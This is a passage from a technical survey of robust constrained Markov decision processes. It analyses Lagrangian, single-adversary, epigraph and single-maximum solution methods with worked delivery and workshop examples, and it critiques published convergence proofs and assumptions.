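A second reason for caution is that Zhang's class leaves out policies that randomise at each step, which can raise the lowest achievable worst-case objective cost. Take a state $s$ and a state $z$ with no exit, again with $\gamma=1/2$. In $s$, action $a_0$ stays with probability $1/2$, action $a_1$ stays with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and each otherwise moves to $z$. The objective cost is 1 per step in $s$, and the constraint cost is 1 per step except when the decision-maker plays $a_1$ in $s$. A stationary policy that plays $a_1$ with probability $x$ has worst-case costs $J_0=4/(3-x)$ and $J_1=2-4x/(3+x)$. With a limit of $3/2$ on $J_1$, the best mixture of the two deterministic policies chooses each with probability $1/2$ and has a worst-case objective cost of $5/3$. The stationary policy with $x=3/7$ also meets the limit, and its worst-case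 objective cost is $14/9$.

Zhang and colleagues say that mixing gives a solution no worse than that of the original problem, which is over deterministic policies. To guarantee an optimum no worse than the RCMDP's over stationary policies, the mixture must also include randomised stationary policies, and the policy player must then search among those in every round. The difficulty of that search is a separate question from duality. The NP-hardness result of Kitamura and colleagues does not settle it by itself, since that result is about whether a single safe stationary policy exists.

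## Can the Lagrangian be solved by gradient methods or by a single adversary?

Even with the right multiplier and no duality gap, one still has to minimise the Lagrangian over policies. The Lagrangian adds worst cases from different kernels, so neither dynamic programming nor linear programming applies to this problem. Researchers have tried gradient descent on the sum, but it can stop at a bad policy. They have also replaced the separate adversaries with a single one, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP. This method is efficient, but it can return an unsafe policy if the algorithm fixes the multiplier before the policy.

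### When the gradients cancel

A policy gradient method treats the action probabilities as adjustable numbers. It computes how the cost changes with each of them, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, and then moves the result to the nearest valid policy. Under a single kernel $P$ the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J_P(\pi)}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=d(s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted time spent in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ once in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. In an ordinary MDP in which every state has some chance of being the first, a policy that no small step can improve is optimal. For a worst-case cost the same formula applies under the worst kernel. The Lagrangian's gradient therefore adds the objective's gradient under one kernel to $\lambda$ times the constraint's gradient under another, and the two can cancel at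 a policy that is far from the best.

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) prove that descent can get stuck for this reason. For every discount factor, there is an RCMDP with two kernels and one constraint, together with a multiplier and a policy, such that the policy's Lagrangian value is lower than that of all nearby policies but at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$ higher than the best policy's. At $\gamma=0.9$ this gap is about 1.69, compared with a discounted total of 10 for a cost of 1 at every step. The limit $b_1$ does not affect this result because it only shifts the Lagrangian by a constant.

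Their example has four states and starts in each with probability $1/4$. Only $s_1$ and $s_2$ offer a choice.

| State and action | Objective cost | Constraint cost | Next state under $P_1$ | Next state under $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, $a_1$ | $\delta$ | 1 | $s_2$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_1$, $a_2$ | 1 | $-\delta$ | $s_2$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$, $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
| $s_2$, $a_2$ | 1 | $1-\delta$ | $s_2$ | $s_2$ |
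| $s_3$ | 1 | 0 | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
| $s_4$ | 0 | 1 | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |

The states $s_3$ and $s_4$ are there to make $P_1$ the worst kernel for the objective and $P_2$ the worst for the constraint, whatever the policy. Take $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities of $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$. Leaving out the constant $-b_1$, the worst-case costs and their sum are

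$$J_0=9.75-0.95\,x_1\,\frac{0.25+4.5x_2}{1+0.9x_2},\qquad J_1=9.25+0.2625x_1+0.2375x_2,$$

$$J_0+J_1\approx 19+0.025x_1+0.2375x_2-\frac{4.06\,x_1x_2}{1+0.9x_2}.$$

The fraction in $J_0$ is the discounted number of visits to $s_1$ under $P_1$. It rises from 0.25 to 2.5 as $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1.

"Always $a_2$" has $x_1=x_2=0$ and a Lagrangian value of 19. Raising either probability alone increases the value, and so does raising both by a tiny amount, because the product $x_1x_2$ is then negligible. Yet "always $a_1$" has a value of 17.125. Playing $a_1$ in $s_1$ lowers the objective cost under $P_1$ but raises the constraint cost under $P_2$ by slightly more, so it lowers the Lagrangian only if the agent returns to $s_1$ often under $P_1$. Returning requires $a_1$ in $s_2$, which does not lower the value while the agent plays $a_2$ in $s_1$. With $\delta=0$ the two gradients cancel, and a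 positive $\delta$ turns the flat point into a strict local minimum.

The two policies differ by $(\gamma-3\delta)/(4(1-\gamma))$, which is 1.875 here. The published proof sets $\delta=\gamma/4$, which gives only a third of the stated bound, but any positive $\delta$ up to $\gamma/12$ gives the full bound, so the theorem is correct.

The trap in this instance lies far above the minimum, but only starting points very close to "always $a_2$" lead to it. Gradient descent from a policy that picks each action with equal probability in both states reaches "always $a_1$". In a version that Kitamura and colleagues plot, with $\gamma=0.4$ and $\delta=0.09$, descent ends in the trap from every start with both probabilities below 0.23, but the trap lies only 0.054 above the minimum. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for gradient descent but doesn't show that descent usually fails.

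By the theorem, this multiplier also maximises the dual for some limit. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, that limit is 9.75, which is the highest constraint cost any policy can incur, so it excludes no policies. This is easily fixed by adding a fifth starting state, where the agent chooses between one unit of objective cost and one unit of constraint cost and the process then ends. The agent is indifferent there at $\lambda=1$, so $\lambda=1$ is now the best multiplier for a range of limits that do exclude policies. There is no duality gap, but the trap remains, so an algorithm can have the correct multiplier and a Lagrangian with the correct optimum and still stop at a poor policy.

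The erratum that withdrew the same paper's convergence guarantee does not affect this theorem. The error is in the proof of a different claim, about a function that replaces the weighted sum with a maximum. That proof replaces a minimum over a set with a minimum over its convex hull, which is not valid in general. The proof of this theorem calculates the costs and gradients of one explicit example and does not use that step. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) show that, with two kernels, even a robust MDP without constraints can have a strict local minimum that is not optimal.

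### The trap with a rectangular set

The example depends on its set of two kernels not being (s,a)-rectangular. If the adversary could choose each transition independently, it could attack the objective by sending $s_3$ and $s_4$ to $s_3$ while keeping the agent in $s_2$ after $a_1$. The agent would then never return to $s_1$, so "always $a_1$" would lose its advantage and "always $a_2$" would be the true minimum.

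Such traps can still occur when the uncertainty set is rectangular. The workshop example has a convex, (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set. Its Lagrangian has slope $3/4-\lambda/4$ at $x=0$ ("never leave"), which is positive for $\lambda<3$, and slope $48/121-16\lambda/81$ at $x=1$ ("always try to leave"), which is negative for $\lambda>243/121\approx 2.01$. Both policies are therefore strict local minima for every multiplier between 2.01 and 3. At $\lambda=2.9$ their values are 0.322 and 0.223 respectively, and a descent that starts near "never leave" stays at that higher minimum.

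This also disrupts the search for the multiplier. To represent earlier Lagrangian methods, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) use an algorithm that starts each descent from the previous policy, then raises or lowers the multiplier according to the constraint violation. In the workshop example, suppose the algorithm starts at "never leave". This policy exceeds the limit by $1/9$, so the multiplier rises. The policy stays the same as the multiplier passes its best value, $27/11\approx 2.45$, and descent moves to "always try to leave" only when the multiplier reaches 3. The new policy is below the limit by $1/9$, so the multiplier falls until it reaches 2.01 and the policy switches back. With small steps, this cycle repeats forever and the algorithm never settles at the best stationary policy, $x=8/17$.

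### One adversary for the whole sum

The alternative is to add the costs first and then look for a single worst kernel:

$$L_{\text{one}}(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[J_{c_0,P}(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_{c_n,P}(\pi)-b_n\big)\Big].$$

For fixed multipliers, the bracket is, up to a constant, the expected total of the single cost $c_0+\sum_n\lambda_nc_n$. Minimising $L_{\text{one}}$ over policies then means solving an ordinary robust MDP, which value iteration does when the uncertainty set is rectangular. This minimisation also needs only one simulator, since all costs come from the same trajectories.

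The new value is never larger than the old one. Let $\hat P$ be a kernel that attains the maximum. Then

$$L_{\text{one}}(\pi,\lambda)=J_{c_0,\hat P}(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_{c_n,\hat P}(\pi)-b_n\big)\ \le\ J_0(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n\big)=L(\pi,\lambda),$$

because each cost under $\hat P$ is at most its own worst case and the multipliers are non-negative. The two sides are equal exactly when some kernel is worst for the objective and for every constraint with a positive multiplier. Minimising over policies and then maximising over multipliers preserves the inequality, so the single-adversary dual value is a lower bound on $D^*$ and hence on the constrained optimum.

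In the delivery example the loss is large enough to change the policy. With a limit of 2 on hazard, the bracket is $8-2p-2\lambda$ in environment A and $7-5p+\lambda(3p-1)$ in environment B. The second minus the first is $(\lambda-1)(1+3p)$, so the adversary picks A when $\lambda<1$ and B when $\lambda>1$, for every $p$. Minimising over $p$ gives

$$\min_p L_{\text{one}}(p,\lambda)=\begin{cases}6-2\lambda & \text{if } 0\le\lambda\le 1,\\ 2+2\lambda & \text{if } 1\le\lambda\le 5/3,\\ 7-\lambda & \text{if } \lambda\ge 5/3.\end{cases}$$

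With a single adversary, the highest value is 6, at $\lambda=0$, where the minimising policy is "always fast". That policy's hazard in environment B is 4, twice the limit. The constrained optimum is $22/3$, which the Lagrangian with separate adversaries reaches at $\lambda=2/3$. At that multiplier the single adversary chooses A, where hazard is zero, so the constraint term lowers the objective by $4/3$ when it should raise it. The calculation is the same for the (s,a)-rectangular version of the set, because the switch from A to B happens at $\lambda=1$ on both routes.

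The function also has a second, lower peak of $16/3$ at $\lambda=5/3$. An ordinary Lagrangian dual cannot have two peaks, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$ and is therefore concave. With a single adversary, the maximum over kernels makes those functions convex, so their minimum need not be concave. The lowest delay that meets the limit is 6 if the day is known to be A and $16/3$ if it is known to be B, so neither peak is calculated for one policy that must handle both days.

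### Which kernel each algorithm trains against

The term RCMDP goes back to *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), which proposed a Lagrangian policy gradient algorithm. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021) develop the approach in more detail in *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*. They start from the Lagrangian with separate worst cases and note that the two worst-case kernels are distinct. They then argue that rewards and constraint costs occur together in reality, so they keep only one set of trajectories, chosen by whether reward or constraint robustness matters more. Rewards and costs do occur together, but this does not justify the step. An RCMDP requires two guarantees to hold whichever environment is the real one, and checking both in one environment does not establish them.

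In their main algorithm, the adversary attacks only the reward, and the same trajectories then update both the policy and the multiplier. In the delivery example, the algorithm always trains in environment A, where it observes zero hazard, so the multiplier falls to zero and the policy becomes "always fast". Their actor-critic variant, which learns a value for each state alongside the policy, has the adversary attack the weighted sum instead. They correctly prove that the corresponding Bellman operator shrinks errors, but this operator belongs to the robust MDP with the combined cost, so the proof does not cover the original limits.

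Russel and colleagues also prove that the main algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. They assume, among other things, that for any fixed multiplier the policy updates converge to the same point from any start, and that this point changes smoothly with the multiplier. This rules out the kind of trap described above. To justify working with the dual, they cite a strong duality theorem for ordinary constrained problems, but the theorem does not carry over to robust ones.

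Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, use separate adversaries for reward and constraint cost. Their R3C objective (robust return, robust constraint) maintains two value estimates. At each step, one adversary picks the next-state distribution with the lowest future reward, another picks the one with the highest future constraint cost, and the algorithm combines the results as $V-\lambda V_C$. The multiplier correctly rises or falls with the worst-case constraint cost. A second objective, RC, is robust only in the constraint and uses an ordinary expected return. They intend it for cases where disturbances affect safety much more than performance.

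The convergence result for R3C covers only policy evaluation. For a fixed policy and a rectangular uncertainty set, each of the two estimates converges to its own worst-case value. No theorem in the paper covers the inner problem of finding the policy that minimises the combination, where gradient descent can get stuck. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that R3C has to run several differently configured simulators for one step from the same state. This restricts it to a discrete set of environments and requires more computation with every added constraint.

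The table gives the solution of the delivery example for each choice of adversary when the multiplier comes first.

| What the adversary attacks | Environment used | Policy | Dual value | True worst delay and hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay and hazard separately (R3C) | A for delay, B for hazard | $p=1/3$ | $22/3$ | $22/3$, 2 |
| Delay only | A | always fast | 6 | 6, 4 |
| Hazard only | B | $p=1/3$ | $16/3$ | $22/3$, 2 |
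| Weighted sum | A | always fast | 6 | 6, 4 |

Where the table gives $p=1/3$, the solver must again keep the hazard at exactly 2. Using an adversary that maximises only the hazard gives a safe policy but understates the worst-case delay by 2. This method finds the best policy here because the fast route is quicker on both days. If the slow route were quicker on icy days, the method would always choose the slow route, even though randomising between the two might reduce the worst-case delay.

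### Choosing the policy before the multiplier

Bossens proposed a way to keep a single adversary in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Bossens and Nitanda state the objective, which they call the robust Lagrangian, as

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big[J_{c_0,P}(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_{c_n,P}(\pi)-b_n\big)\Big].$$

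The expression in brackets is the same as before, but the policy is now chosen first, and the adversary's kernel and the multipliers are chosen in response. As in the min-max form with separate worst cases, a safe policy has value $J_0(\pi)$ and an unsafe one has infinite value. Here the value is infinite because the adversary can choose a kernel under which the policy breaks a limit. The problem is therefore exactly the RCMDP, and the delivery example again gives $p=1/3$ and $22/3$.

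One kernel is enough here because the adversary never needs the worst delay and the worst hazard at once. It chooses the worst hazard if the policy is unsafe and the worst delay if the policy is safe. Bossens and Nitanda assume that some policy is strictly safe under every kernel, but the equivalence holds without that assumption.

It does need unlimited multipliers. Suppose an implementation caps $\lambda$ at some number $\Lambda$ greater than 2. For $p$ above $1/3$ the value is then the larger of $8-2p$, from A, and $7-5p+\Lambda(3p-1)$, from B. Slightly above $1/3$ the first is still larger, because moving to B costs the adversary 2 units of delay and the small excess hazard does not make up for it. The minimum lies where the two are equal, and there the hazard is

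$$2+\frac{2}{\Lambda-1}.$$

A cap of 11 gives a hazard of 2.2 and a cap of 101 gives 2.02, but no finite cap gives a safe policy. With separate adversaries, any cap above $2/3$ gives $p=1/3$ exactly. A single adversary therefore preserves the optimum in principle, but getting close to it in practice requires large multipliers or a slightly stricter limit.

An algorithm that updates one quantity at a time can also fail to preserve the order. Suppose the policy is "always fast" and $\lambda=0$. The adversary's best reply is A. The hazard in A is zero, so a multiplier that responds only to the hazard in the adversary's current environment stays at zero, and "always fast" is the best policy for A. The policy, kernel and multiplier therefore stop changing, even though the joint maximum over kernels and multipliers is infinite at this policy. To avoid this, the algorithm has to search for the kernel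 and the multiplier together, or measure each violation under its own worst kernel.

### What the mirror-descent rate guarantees

Bossens and Nitanda optimise the robust Lagrangian by mirror descent. The policy update multiplies each action's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the action's estimated cost $Q(s,a)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A similar update moves the transition kernel towards higher cost. In each round, the algorithm takes many steps on the kernel so that the adversary's response is nearly optimal. The policy optimisation extends PMD-PD, a primal-dual method for ordinary CMDPs, and the multiplier update uses the constraint cost under the current kernel.

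They report that the distance from the optimum of the robust Lagrangian shrinks at a rate of order $T^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $T$ measures the length of the run. Halving this error takes about eight times as long. They base their claim that robustness does not slow convergence on PMD-PD, which has the same rate for a single known kernel when it works from samples. The result applies to softmax policies, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a free parameter, and to costs estimated from samples. It assumes that some policy is strictly safe under every kernel, and the main theorem covers uncertainty sets that limit each transition distribution's distance from a nominal one in an $\ell_p$ norm. The theory of the adversary's updates also requires the uncertainty sets to be convex and rectangular.

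Bossens and Nitanda describe the limit point as the global optimum of the RCMDP, whereas they say earlier methods reach only a local optimum or a stationary point. But if the policy is in fact chosen first, the robust Lagrangian has the same optimum as the RCMDP, and Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that approximating this optimum is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. A convergence rate in $T$ does not contradict this hardness result, because the rate's constants may grow exponentially with the number of states, or the assumptions may exclude the hard instances. If the constants were polynomial and the assumptions admitted hard instances, however, the algorithm would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently using randomisation, which few researchers believe is possible.

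## Do forms without multipliers keep the same optimum?

A multiplier sets how much weight a constraint gets in the objective, and in the workshop example no multiplier leads to the best safe stationary policy. Several researchers have therefore dropped multipliers. One approach treats the objective as an extra constraint and looks for the tightest limit that some policy can meet. Another minimises the larger of a scaled-down objective and the worst violation. A third lowers a constraint cost when the policy breaks a limit and the objective when it doesn't. The algebra behind these forms is short and mostly exact, but each still requires minimising over policies. Because the RCMDP is NP-hard, no exact reformulation can make that minimisation easy in general.

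### Turning the objective into a limit

The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph, and the function's minimum is the height of the lowest point in that set. For an RCMDP, this means choosing a policy and a threshold $y$ together:

$$\min_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_0(\pi)\le y\ \text{ and }\ J_n(\pi)\le b_n\ \text{ for every } n.$$

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) combine all $N+1$ conditions into a single number,

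$$F(y)=\min_\pi\ \max\big\{J_0(\pi)-y,\ J_1(\pi)-b_1,\ \dots,\ J_N(\pi)-b_N\big\}.$$

For a given policy, the maximum is the largest amount by which the policy exceeds any limit, with $y$ counted as a limit on the objective. $F(y)$ is the smallest value of this maximum over all policies. The epigraph form of the RCMDP is the problem of finding the smallest $y$ with $F(y)\le 0$.

The epigraph form preserves both the optimal value and the optimal policies. Let $v^*$ be the constrained optimum, and suppose first that $F(y)\le 0$. Worst-case costs are continuous in the policy and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so some policy attains the minimum. That policy has $J_n\le b_n$ for every $n$ and $J_0\le y$, so it is safe and $v^*\le y$. Now suppose $y\ge v^*$. An optimal policy of the RCMDP makes every term in the maximum zero or negative, so $F(y)\le 0$. The smallest $y$ with $F(y)\le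 0$ is therefore $v^*$. At $y=v^*$, any policy that attains the minimum is safe and has $J_0\le v^*$, so it is optimal.

The proof uses neither convexity nor Slater's condition. The epigraph form only requires checking whether the point $(0,\dots,0,y)$ is in the set $A$ from the duality proof. This takes no supporting hyperplane, so $A$ need not be convex. In the workshop example, $J_0-y$ rises with $x$ and $J_1-17/9$ falls, so the larger of the two is lowest where they cross. For $y=3/10$ they cross at $x=8/17$, where both are zero, and this $x$ gives the best safe stationary policy.

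In the delivery example,

$$F(y)=\min_p\ \max\{8-2p-y,\ 3p-1\}.$$

The first term falls with $p$ and the second rises. They are equal at $p=(9-y)/5$, which is a valid probability for $y$ between 4 and 9. In that range, $F(y)=(22-3y)/5$, so $F$ is zero at $y=22/3$, where $p=1/3$, as expected.

### Searching for the threshold

Raising $y$ lowers one term of the maximum and leaves the others unchanged, so $F$ never increases with $y$, and bisection can find $v^*$. The algorithm starts with an interval that contains $v^*$ and computes $F$ at the midpoint. If $F$ is positive, $v^*$ lies above the midpoint and the algorithm discards the lower half; otherwise it discards the upper half. For the delivery example, with a starting interval of 0 to 10, the first six steps are:

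| Threshold $y$ | $F(y)$ | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | raise $y$ |
| 7.5 | −0.1 | lower $y$ |
| 6.25 | 0.65 | raise $y$ |
| 6.875 | 0.275 | raise $y$ |
| 7.1875 | 0.0875 | raise $y$ |
| 7.34375 | −0.00625 | lower $y$ |

The optimum now lies between 7.1875 and 7.34375. The algorithm returns the policy for the upper end, because $F\le 0$ there guarantees that a safe policy exists. That policy is $p=0.33125$, with a delay of 7.3375 and a hazard of 1.994. Ten steps in total would narrow the interval to less than 0.01.

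In practice, the algorithm evaluates worst-case costs with error $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, and the policy it finds for a given $y$ may miss the minimum by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Kitamura and colleagues state that after $K$ steps the returned policy is within $2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+2^{-K}H$ of optimal, where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1.

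The printed rule compares the estimate of $F$ with zero, which can make the bound fail. Suppose both routes had a worst-case hazard of exactly 2. Every policy would be safe, and the best would be "always fast", with a delay of 6. If the evaluator overstates hazard by 0.01, the estimate of $F$ is at least 0.01 for every $y$. The algorithm then raises $y$ at every step, and the upper end of its interval stays at 10. At $y=10$, the larger of $J_0-10$ and 0 is zero for every policy, so the inner minimisation may return "always slow", with a delay of 8. That would be an error of 2, but the bound allows only 0.02 plus the width of the interval.

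Accepting a threshold whenever the estimate is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ fixes this. Every $y\ge v^*$ then passes the test, so the upper end finishes at most $2^{-K}H$ above $v^*$. The policy returned for that threshold exceeds it and the limits by at most $2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})$, which gives the stated bound.

### What is left for the inner loop

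The search takes little computation, and all the difficulty is in computing $F(y)$, which amounts to solving a robust MDP whose adversary chooses a cost function as well as a kernel. The available cost functions are $c_n-(1-\gamma)b_n$ for $n=0,\dots,N$, with $b_0=y$; subtracting $(1-\gamma)b_n$ at every step takes $b_n$ off the discounted total. The adversary must keep the same cost function for the whole run, so the choice of cost is not rectangular, even if the choice of kernel is, and dynamic programming does not apply. If the adversary could switch cost functions between states, for example from delay to hazard, the Bellman equation would apply, but to a different problem.

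Kitamura and colleagues use a policy gradient method for this step. For a fixed $y$, it repeats the following:

1. Evaluate the worst-case objective cost and the worst-case cost of every constraint under the current policy.
2. Find the largest of $J_0-y$ and the differences $J_n-b_n$.
3. Take a policy gradient step to lower that one cost, using its own worst kernel.

The method returns the policy with the smallest maximum among those it produced. This is a single stationary policy, so the method doesn't need to average policies or draw one at random.

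In the delivery example with $y=22/3$, a run that starts at $p=1$ has a hazard 2 above its limit and a delay $4/3$ below its threshold, so it lowers $p$. A run that starts at $p=0$ has a delay $2/3$ above the threshold and a hazard 1 below the limit, so it raises $p$. Both runs end within about a step of $p=1/3$.

The main motivation for the epigraph form was that following one gradient at a time might avoid the cancelling gradients that trapped the Lagrangian method. But the gradients can still conflict when two terms of the maximum are equal, which is usually the case at the solution. The method then alternates between the two gradients, and over many steps the policy moves in the direction of a weighted average of them. In general, this average can be zero at a policy that is not optimal. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that this never happens if every state can be the initial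 state, and that the whole algorithm therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ evaluations. They have since withdrawn this guarantee. The equivalence and the bisection do not depend on that claim and still reduce an RCMDP to a short series of minimisations, but this helps only if those minimisations can be carried out.

### One maximum and no search

A loop inside a loop is slow when the inner problem is expensive. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, add that bisection works only if the evaluation is exact. That is too strong if the error has a known bound, because a tolerance then deals with it, but random noise does make every comparison more expensive. They propose to solve one problem, once:

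$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\kappa},\ \max_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n\big)\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a large fixed number and all costs are non-negative. If a policy breaks a limit by more than $J_0/\kappa$, the violation is the larger term and the method reduces it. Otherwise the method reduces the objective.

Ganguly and colleagues call the two problems almost equivalent, and a short comparison shows what "almost" means. Let $\hat\pi$ minimise the new problem. An optimal policy of the RCMDP is safe, so its violation terms are at most zero and its maximum is $v^*/\kappa$. The maximum of $\hat\pi$ is no larger, and this applies to each of its terms:

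$$J_0(\hat\pi)\le v^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_n(\hat\pi)-b_n\le\frac{v^*}{\kappa}\le\frac{H}{\kappa}.$$

The minimiser therefore has no higher cost than the best safe policy and exceeds each limit by at most $H/\kappa$. Ganguly and colleagues set $\kappa=2H/\varepsilon$ to keep violations below $\varepsilon$, but by the argument above, half that value is enough.

In the delivery example, the terms $(8-2p)/\kappa$ and $3p-1$ are equal at $p=(\kappa+8)/(3\kappa+2)$ if $\kappa\ge 3$, and the violation is

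$$\frac{22}{3\kappa+2}.$$

| $\kappa$ | $p$ | Worst-case delay | Worst-case hazard (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.563 | 6.875 | 2.688 |
| 50 | 0.382 | 7.237 | 2.145 |
| 100 | 0.358 | 7.285 | 2.073 |
| RCMDP optimum | 0.333 | 7.333 | 2 |

No finite $\kappa$ gives a safe policy here. At $p=1/3$ the violation is zero but the objective term is still positive, so going slightly over the limit lowers the maximum. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the violation but also weakens the objective's influence. To bring the objective cost within $\varepsilon$ of $v^*$, an algorithm has to minimise the maximum to within $\varepsilon/\kappa$. If the objective term disappeared, every safe policy, however slow, would be a minimiser.

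Tightening the limits removes the violation. Replacing each $b_n$ by $b_n-\xi$ changes the problem in a way that this identity makes plain:

$$\max\Big\{\frac{J_0}{\kappa},\ J_n-b_n+\xi\Big\}=\xi+\max\Big\{\frac{J_0-\kappa\xi}{\kappa},\ J_n-b_n\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side is the inner problem of the epigraph form with threshold $y=\kappa\xi$, except that the objective's excess over the threshold is divided by $\kappa$. The equivalence proof still applies because it uses only signs, which don't change when dividing by a positive number. So if $\kappa\xi=v^*$, the minimisers are exactly the optimal policies of the RCMDP. If $\kappa\xi$ is larger, they are safe but may be suboptimal, and if it is smaller, they may be unsafe.

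With $\kappa=100$ in the delivery example, $\xi=22/300\approx 0.0733$ gives $p=1/3$ exactly. Rounding up to $\xi=0.1$ gives $p\approx 0.325$, with a hazard of 1.974 and a delay of 7.351, which is 0.018 above the optimum. Choosing $\xi$ exactly requires knowing $v^*$, which is the value the bisection searches for. The single-maximum form avoids that search by fixing a guess for $v^*$ in advance, which is zero without tightening.

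With a cautious guess, the minimiser is still safe if $\kappa\xi\ge H$ and some policy meets the tightened limits. Its cost is then no higher than that of the best policy under those limits.

### What the bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ assumes

Ganguly and colleagues minimise the maximum with an algorithm they call robust natural policy gradient (RNPG). In each iteration, it evaluates all worst-case costs and selects the largest term, as the inner loop of the epigraph method does. It then lowers that term with a mirror-descent step like the one Bossens and Nitanda use. It returns the policy with the smallest maximum it has found.

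Their main theorem concerns the tightened problem with $\kappa=2H/\min\{\xi,1\}$. It claims that the returned policy is fully safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of iterations of order

$$\frac{|S|\log|A|}{\varepsilon^2\,\xi^2\,(1-\gamma)^2\,(1-\beta)^2}.$$

Besides a sufficiently accurate evaluator of worst-case costs, the theorem has three assumptions:

- An optimal policy stays at least $\xi$ below every limit, and $\xi$ is known.
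- For some $\beta<1$, every kernel $P$ in the set satisfies $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta P^{o}(s'\mid s,a)$ for all $s$, $a$ and $s'$, where $P^{o}$ is the nominal kernel.
- A single policy minimises the maximum from every starting state.

The assumption that an optimal policy has slack is stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy be strictly safe. In the delivery example the optimal hazard is exactly 2, so the assumption fails for every positive $\xi$. If the assumption holds, the limits usually have no effect on the optimal cost. Policies close enough to an optimal policy with slack are also safe, so none of them can have a lower objective cost. The optimal policy is therefore a local minimum of $J_0$ among all policies, safe or not. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the kind that Ganguly and colleagues use, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that a local minimum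 of a worst-case cost is also a global one, provided that every state can be the initial state. The same policy would then remain optimal if the limits were removed. The algorithm could still help by avoiding unsafe policies with the same objective cost.

Ganguly and colleagues explain the assumption about $\beta$ as requiring the nominal kernel to give positive probability to anything that can really happen. The inequality is much stricter, because under it the adversary cannot raise any transition probability by a factor of $1/\gamma$ or more. The factor must stay below 1.11 at $\gamma=0.9$ and below 1.01 at $\gamma=0.99$. The workshop example satisfies the assumption at $\gamma=1/2$ with a nominal $q$ of $1/2$ and $\beta=3/4$. At $\gamma=0.9$ it fails for any nominal $q$, because $\beta q$ and $\beta(1-q)$ would each have to be at least $0.9\times 3/4=0.675$, but their sum is less than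 1.

A rectangular robust MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but when limits are added there is often no such policy. Suppose the delivery vehicle may also start at a depot, from which it reaches the junction only half the time and otherwise has no delay or hazard. From the depot, "always fast" has a worst-case hazard of 2 and is the best policy. From the junction, the best $p$ is close to $1/3$, so no single $p$ minimises the maximum from both starting states.

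Even where such a policy exists, the proof as published requires the inequality to hold for each cost separately, while the assumption compares only the maxima. For example, if hazard is the largest term at the start, the proof relies on the minimiser's hazard being no higher than the current policy's in every later state. But in some later state the current policy might have an objective term of 0.3 and a hazard term of 0.1, while the minimiser has 0.2 for both. The minimiser then has the smaller maximum but the higher hazard.

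The number of iterations also grows faster with the horizon than the stated bound suggests. By the calculation in the paper's appendix, bringing the maximum within $e$ of its minimum takes on the order of $1/\big(e^2(1-\gamma)^2(1-\beta)^2\big)$ iterations, ignoring the numbers of states and actions. The theorem needs $e=\varepsilon/\kappa$, which is $\varepsilon\xi(1-\gamma)/2$ for $\xi\le 1$, so the power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ should be four instead of two. Since the nominal kernel is in the set, $\beta$ is at least $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\beta)^2$ adds at least two more powers. At $\gamma=0.9$, these factors multiply to at least a million.

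A second theorem drops the assumption of slack at the optimum. It sets $\xi=0$ and $\kappa=2H/\varepsilon$ and allows violations of up to $\varepsilon$. The required accuracy is $e=\varepsilon^2/(2H)$, so the number of iterations grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The proof still relies on the other two assumptions. If the NP-hard instances with $\beta$ bounded away from 1 satisfied those assumptions, the theorem would imply P = NP.

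The single maximum avoids the search over thresholds but needs a more accurate inner solver. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it requires an accuracy of $5\times10^{-6}$, while the epigraph form needs about 0.0025 at each of about 11 thresholds. If both used an inner solver whose iterations grow as $1/e^2$ in the accuracy $e$, the single maximum would need about 250,000 times as many iterations as the epigraph form needs for one threshold. These are worst-case bounds, and Ganguly and colleagues report shorter run times for their method in tests. In those tests, they fix $\kappa$ at 50 and use no $\xi$. In the delivery example, these settings leave the hazard 0.145 above its limit.

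### Switching between limits and objective

Ma and colleagues go back to the epigraph form before the conditions are combined, with $J_0\le y$ alongside $J_n\le b_n$. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not search for $y$ by bisection. It uses $y$ to record the cost of an acceptable policy it has already found. For costs and a tolerance $\delta$, each iteration evaluates the current policy and applies one of these rules:

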